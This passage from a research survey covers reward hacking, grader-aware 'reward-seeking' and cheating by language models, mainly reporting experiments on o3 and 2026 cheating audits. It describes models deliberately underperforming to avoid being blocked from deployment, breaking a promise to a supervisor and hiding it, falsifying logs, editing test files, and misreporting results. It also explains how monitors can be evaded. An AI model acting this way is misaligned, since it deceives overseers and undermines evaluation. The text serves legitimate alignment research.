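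In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) also found that scores for some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose. They blame uneven weights and aspects that the rubrics leave out.

### Stronger judges and reference answers

Using a stronger judge is the remedy with the clearest support. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It did not remove the problem, however, and a stronger judge costs considerably more to run.

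Better procedures can improve cheaper judges. Soumik asked each judge to reason through a rubric twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time, and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% agreement, the highest of any set-up tested, at about a fifteenth of the cost of the best result from a leading model.

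Reference answers help too. When Gunjal and colleagues let the model that wrote the rubrics see a reference answer, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 32.0% to 35.9%. Without any rubric, giving the judge a reference answer raised the score from 23.9% to 31.7%. However, the judges that accepted empty responses also had reference answers, so reference answers don't prevent every error.

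Adding criteria for what to avoid may not fix one-sided rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing such criteria from their rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, and so write negative criteria that are too vague to matter.

### Mixing signals and changing the evaluator

Another approach is to combine evaluators that fail in different ways. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used answer checks for questions with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination did better than either signal alone. Xia and colleagues added an overall preference signal to their rubrics to recover aspects of quality the rubrics missed. This generally produced better responses than training on one reward or adding several together.

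Developers can also change the evaluator during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the policy trains against a varying rubric. Other teams rewrite the rubric during training, because they can't anticipate faults that appear only as the policy changes. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubrics before training begins. Retraining ordinary reward models reduced overoptimisation in experiments by Wolf and colleagues and sycophancy in experiments by Beigi and colleagues. But Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can develop the same blind spots.

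If none of this is enough, developers can still stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a test that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample answers, and measure how much less likely those answers become when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it, so a smaller drop counts as a higher score. In all four main runs, this score closely followed the panel's, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, it peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's score, although the judge's own marks showed no sign that training should stop.

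### How developers combine evaluators

Developers now use several kinds of evaluator in the same training run, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In 2024, Meta relied on rounds of DPO for Llama 3.

DeepSeek's report, first published in January 2025, gives the recipe for R1 stage by stage. None of the stages uses DPO.

| Stage | Training data | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Thousands of examples of readable reasoning | None during training |
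| Reinforcement learning | Mainly reasoning problems | Answer checks, code tests and a language-consistency reward |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others | Answer checks or an AI judge with a reference answer, to select correct reasoning examples |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,700 steps | Reasoning problems, with general requests in the last 400 steps | Answer checks and code tests for reasoning, reward models for general requests |

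DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 training steps because longer training with them risked reward hacking. The helpfulness model was an ordinary reward model fitted to 66,000 preference pairs, but the labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3. To limit that judge's biases, DeepSeek collected four verdicts on each pair, with the responses in random order, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and kept chosen and rejected responses similar in length overall. A separate safety model was trained on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model also evaluated the reasoning.

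The last stage barely changed R1's results in mathematics but raised its win rate from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard. Both benchmarks use AI judges, and DeepSeek had labelled its preference pairs with ArenaHard's own judging prompt, so the training may have taught R1 to score well with that kind of judge in particular. Human votes suggest that much of the improvement was real, since R1 shared first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

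## Models that act on what they believe the grader rewards, 2025 and 2026

Training reinforces whatever scores well. This is how the agent in CoastRunners learned to circle the lagoon, and how other policies learned to pad their answers or flatter users. They needed no idea of who or what was scoring them, but they had to find an evaluator's error by chance before they could exploit it. Recent language models learn a good deal from their training text about how developers train and test models. A policy can therefore come to represent its *grader*, meaning whatever scores its output, such as a reward model, a set of tests or a monitor. It could then work out what the grader probably rewards and do that, even in a task unlike any in its training.

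### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and metagaming

*Reward hacking* is a kind of behaviour. A coding model that marks difficult tests to be skipped is hacking its reward, but it may only be following a narrow habit that training happened to reinforce.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Here, "believes" is shorthand for holding information that affects what the model does. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example from a late training version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones.

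*Metagaming* is reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a model that was told not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using code anyway, noted that a monitor might see the code run, and decided to comply.

A model can reason about its grader and then ignore what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model may never reward hack, because it behaves well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

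### How reasoning about oversight grew in o3

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability, but metagaming more broadly rose on both kinds of test. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming kept increasing while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the rise.

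Later alignment training had uneven effects. In the log test, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. In another test, where the model found out that a high score would block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance, the misaligned action in this test, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, metagaming appeared in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns.

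Models do not always mention a grader in their written reasoning when they take actions aimed at it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took such actions in 39% to 42% of transcripts but wrote about graders in only 30% to 32%.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measured how a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to do this, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

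The researchers instead used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts written as if some claim were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, because the model might have imitated any response they described.

Instilling one belief about what the grader rewards is not enough to show that a model is trying to satisfy the grader. If the documents claim that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and the model starts writing them, it may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. An early version of the method failed for this kind of reason. Models trained to please one particular party shifted their behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described.

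The final method uses two copies of the same model. The documents for one copy claim that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and those for the other copy claim the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where "rate" is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If the two copies use them in 80% and 30% of programs, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with users has a negative gap.

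A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the study also reports the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate p with ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is a gap of 0.41, and a rise from 98% to 99% is a gap of 0.70.

The team used three style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and catching errors or letting the program fail. They set four parties against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. To cover six pairings, three choices and two directions, they fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint.

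### What changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the same capabilities run of o3. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's lead over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some of the longer tasks.

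The team repeated the experiment with honesty, because using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. In the test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can complete its coding task only with that tool. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise. The last column, calculated from these rates, compares the odds of a broken promise under the two beliefs.

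| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause the dishonesty. Documents saying that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty barely changed its behaviour, while documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty nearly ended the promise-breaking. The early checkpoint broke far fewer promises after either set of documents, perhaps because both made honesty more prominent.

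In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated a broken promise as a serious failure, then reasoned that its responses were usually graded on whether the tests passed. It made the promise and broke it without telling the supervisor. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small early in training and large late in training.

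### Checking the measure on models with known aims

To test whether the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three tests it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, which had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. This is plausible, but the measure could also be faulty.

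A better check used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the test files. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and more explicitly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the trained models had apparently learned something more general than that.

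### Limits of the o3 study

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently. The researchers also needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, so a small gap in a new model could reflect a poor set-up. Documents about one party may be more convincing than those about another, which could distort the size of a gap. But this can't easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints, since all of them learned from the same documents.

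This run rewarded capabilities rather than human preferences, which is the main limit on what it shows about learned evaluators. Højmark and colleagues cite a more relevant 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues. It trained a model on synthetic documents to instil beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the model then acted on those beliefs. A policy with accurate beliefs about AI judges could, for example, format its answers heavily from the start, without first having to learn through training that judges reward this. It is not yet known whether ordinary RLHF makes models seek reward in this way.

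### From cheating to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, on models that learned to reward hack in the company's production training environments. According to Højmark and colleagues, its central finding was that training on overt reward hacking made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that the misbehaviour included sabotaging research.

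One countermeasure in the study was *inoculation prompting*, which changes the training prompts to allow the hack. When the model hacks, training then no longer rewards it for defying its instructions. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy. They cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common interventions can hide the misbehaviour, which then reappears in particular contexts.

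The effect does not always appear. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning when they ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 after its capabilities training. But successful reward hacking had been very rare during that training, so the model had little to generalise from.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested a narrower kind of generalisation, using a dataset of 8,993 model-written tasks with hacks that vary in how harmful they are. Fine-tuning on hacks that do minor harm greatly increased successful hacking where the harm was serious.

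Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models and working in teams with a shared record of submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions promised to accept work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record.

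When developers use a monitor to penalise hacks during training, the model is still rewarded for hacks that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues tested an alternative called GRAFT. When the monitor flags a response, the model still learns from it, but only a separate set of parameters changes, and the developers delete these parameters after training. In their experiments, this deletion could prevent even hacks that the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the task. They have tried GRAFT only with small models and simple monitors.

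### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic looks for reasoning about graders in its models' internal activity as well as in their text. Citing the system cards that Anthropic publishes with new models, Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These included cases where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

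Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to hack from harder ones. This distinction grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than the 5% figure because it links the representation to the model's behaviour. It does not show whether the model would follow the grader against its developers' wishes, which the two-copy method measures.

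A model can become more aware of graders while its ordinary behaviour improves. According to the newsletter article *41 days*, Anthropic called Opus 4.8's growing tendency to reason about evaluation "concerning". The same model was about a quarter as likely as its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned.

### Cheating rates in 2026

Tests in the summer of 2026 found cheating in nearly every leading model. On one of its standard set-ups, the evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model. The model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*,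 audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answers from the test system's files.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less often than rival models on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test by the AI security company Gray Swan. The test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its items are private so that developers cannot train on them. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. For example, one agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

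| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The Claude and Grok figures come from a Ukrainian-language news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. The differences between developers suggest that heavy reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a model that cheats constantly.

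OpenAI's own tests are consistent with this. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other tests found more cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to take a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence only lowered Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, far above their rates in Gray Swan's test. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its own code, which at first made its cheating look like a grader's mistake. The results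 come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

The drop from 34% to 7% looks like reward-seeking, but the extra sentence may also have clarified the task's purpose. Clearer instructions can change behaviour a lot. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure its ability to play chess, and the model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When the prompt linked to a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. Kouremetis found that instructions against cheating reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when given them.

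### Why a good score is not enough

An aligned model and a competent reward-seeker give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. If a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be either, and both would pass a graded honesty test 99% of the time, then seeing the model pass a thousand times should not change the developer's estimate.

Training also can't penalise a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly. If the model predicts wrongly, a penalty may teach it only what this grader rewards. More varied training tasks, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong goal, may not help here, because doing what the grader rewards works in all of them.

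Runs in which the model believes that nobody is grading it are far more informative. If a reward-seeker would cheat in 30% of such runs and an aligned model never would, ten runs without cheating raise the probability that the model is aligned from 50% to about 97%. But it is hard to convince a model that it isn't being graded. A tempting task that looks artificial amounts to another graded test, and Fable 5.2's results suggest that some models now behave differently when a task looks artificial.

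The two-copy method avoids this problem by changing what the model believes about the grader instead of hiding the test. It may stop working if future models recognise that the belief was planted. Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity, which can reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises this gap in Anthropic's own assessment. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against such monitors, or against its written reasoning, may teach it to avoid detection. Developers therefore have reason to keep some of these measurements out of training.

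Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints throughout training, since the finished model may have learned to behave well for either reason. A sudden rise in the grader's gap might show that the grader has begun to reward something its developers did not intend, before the hacking is frequent enough to notice. They have not yet tested the method as an early warning during a live run.
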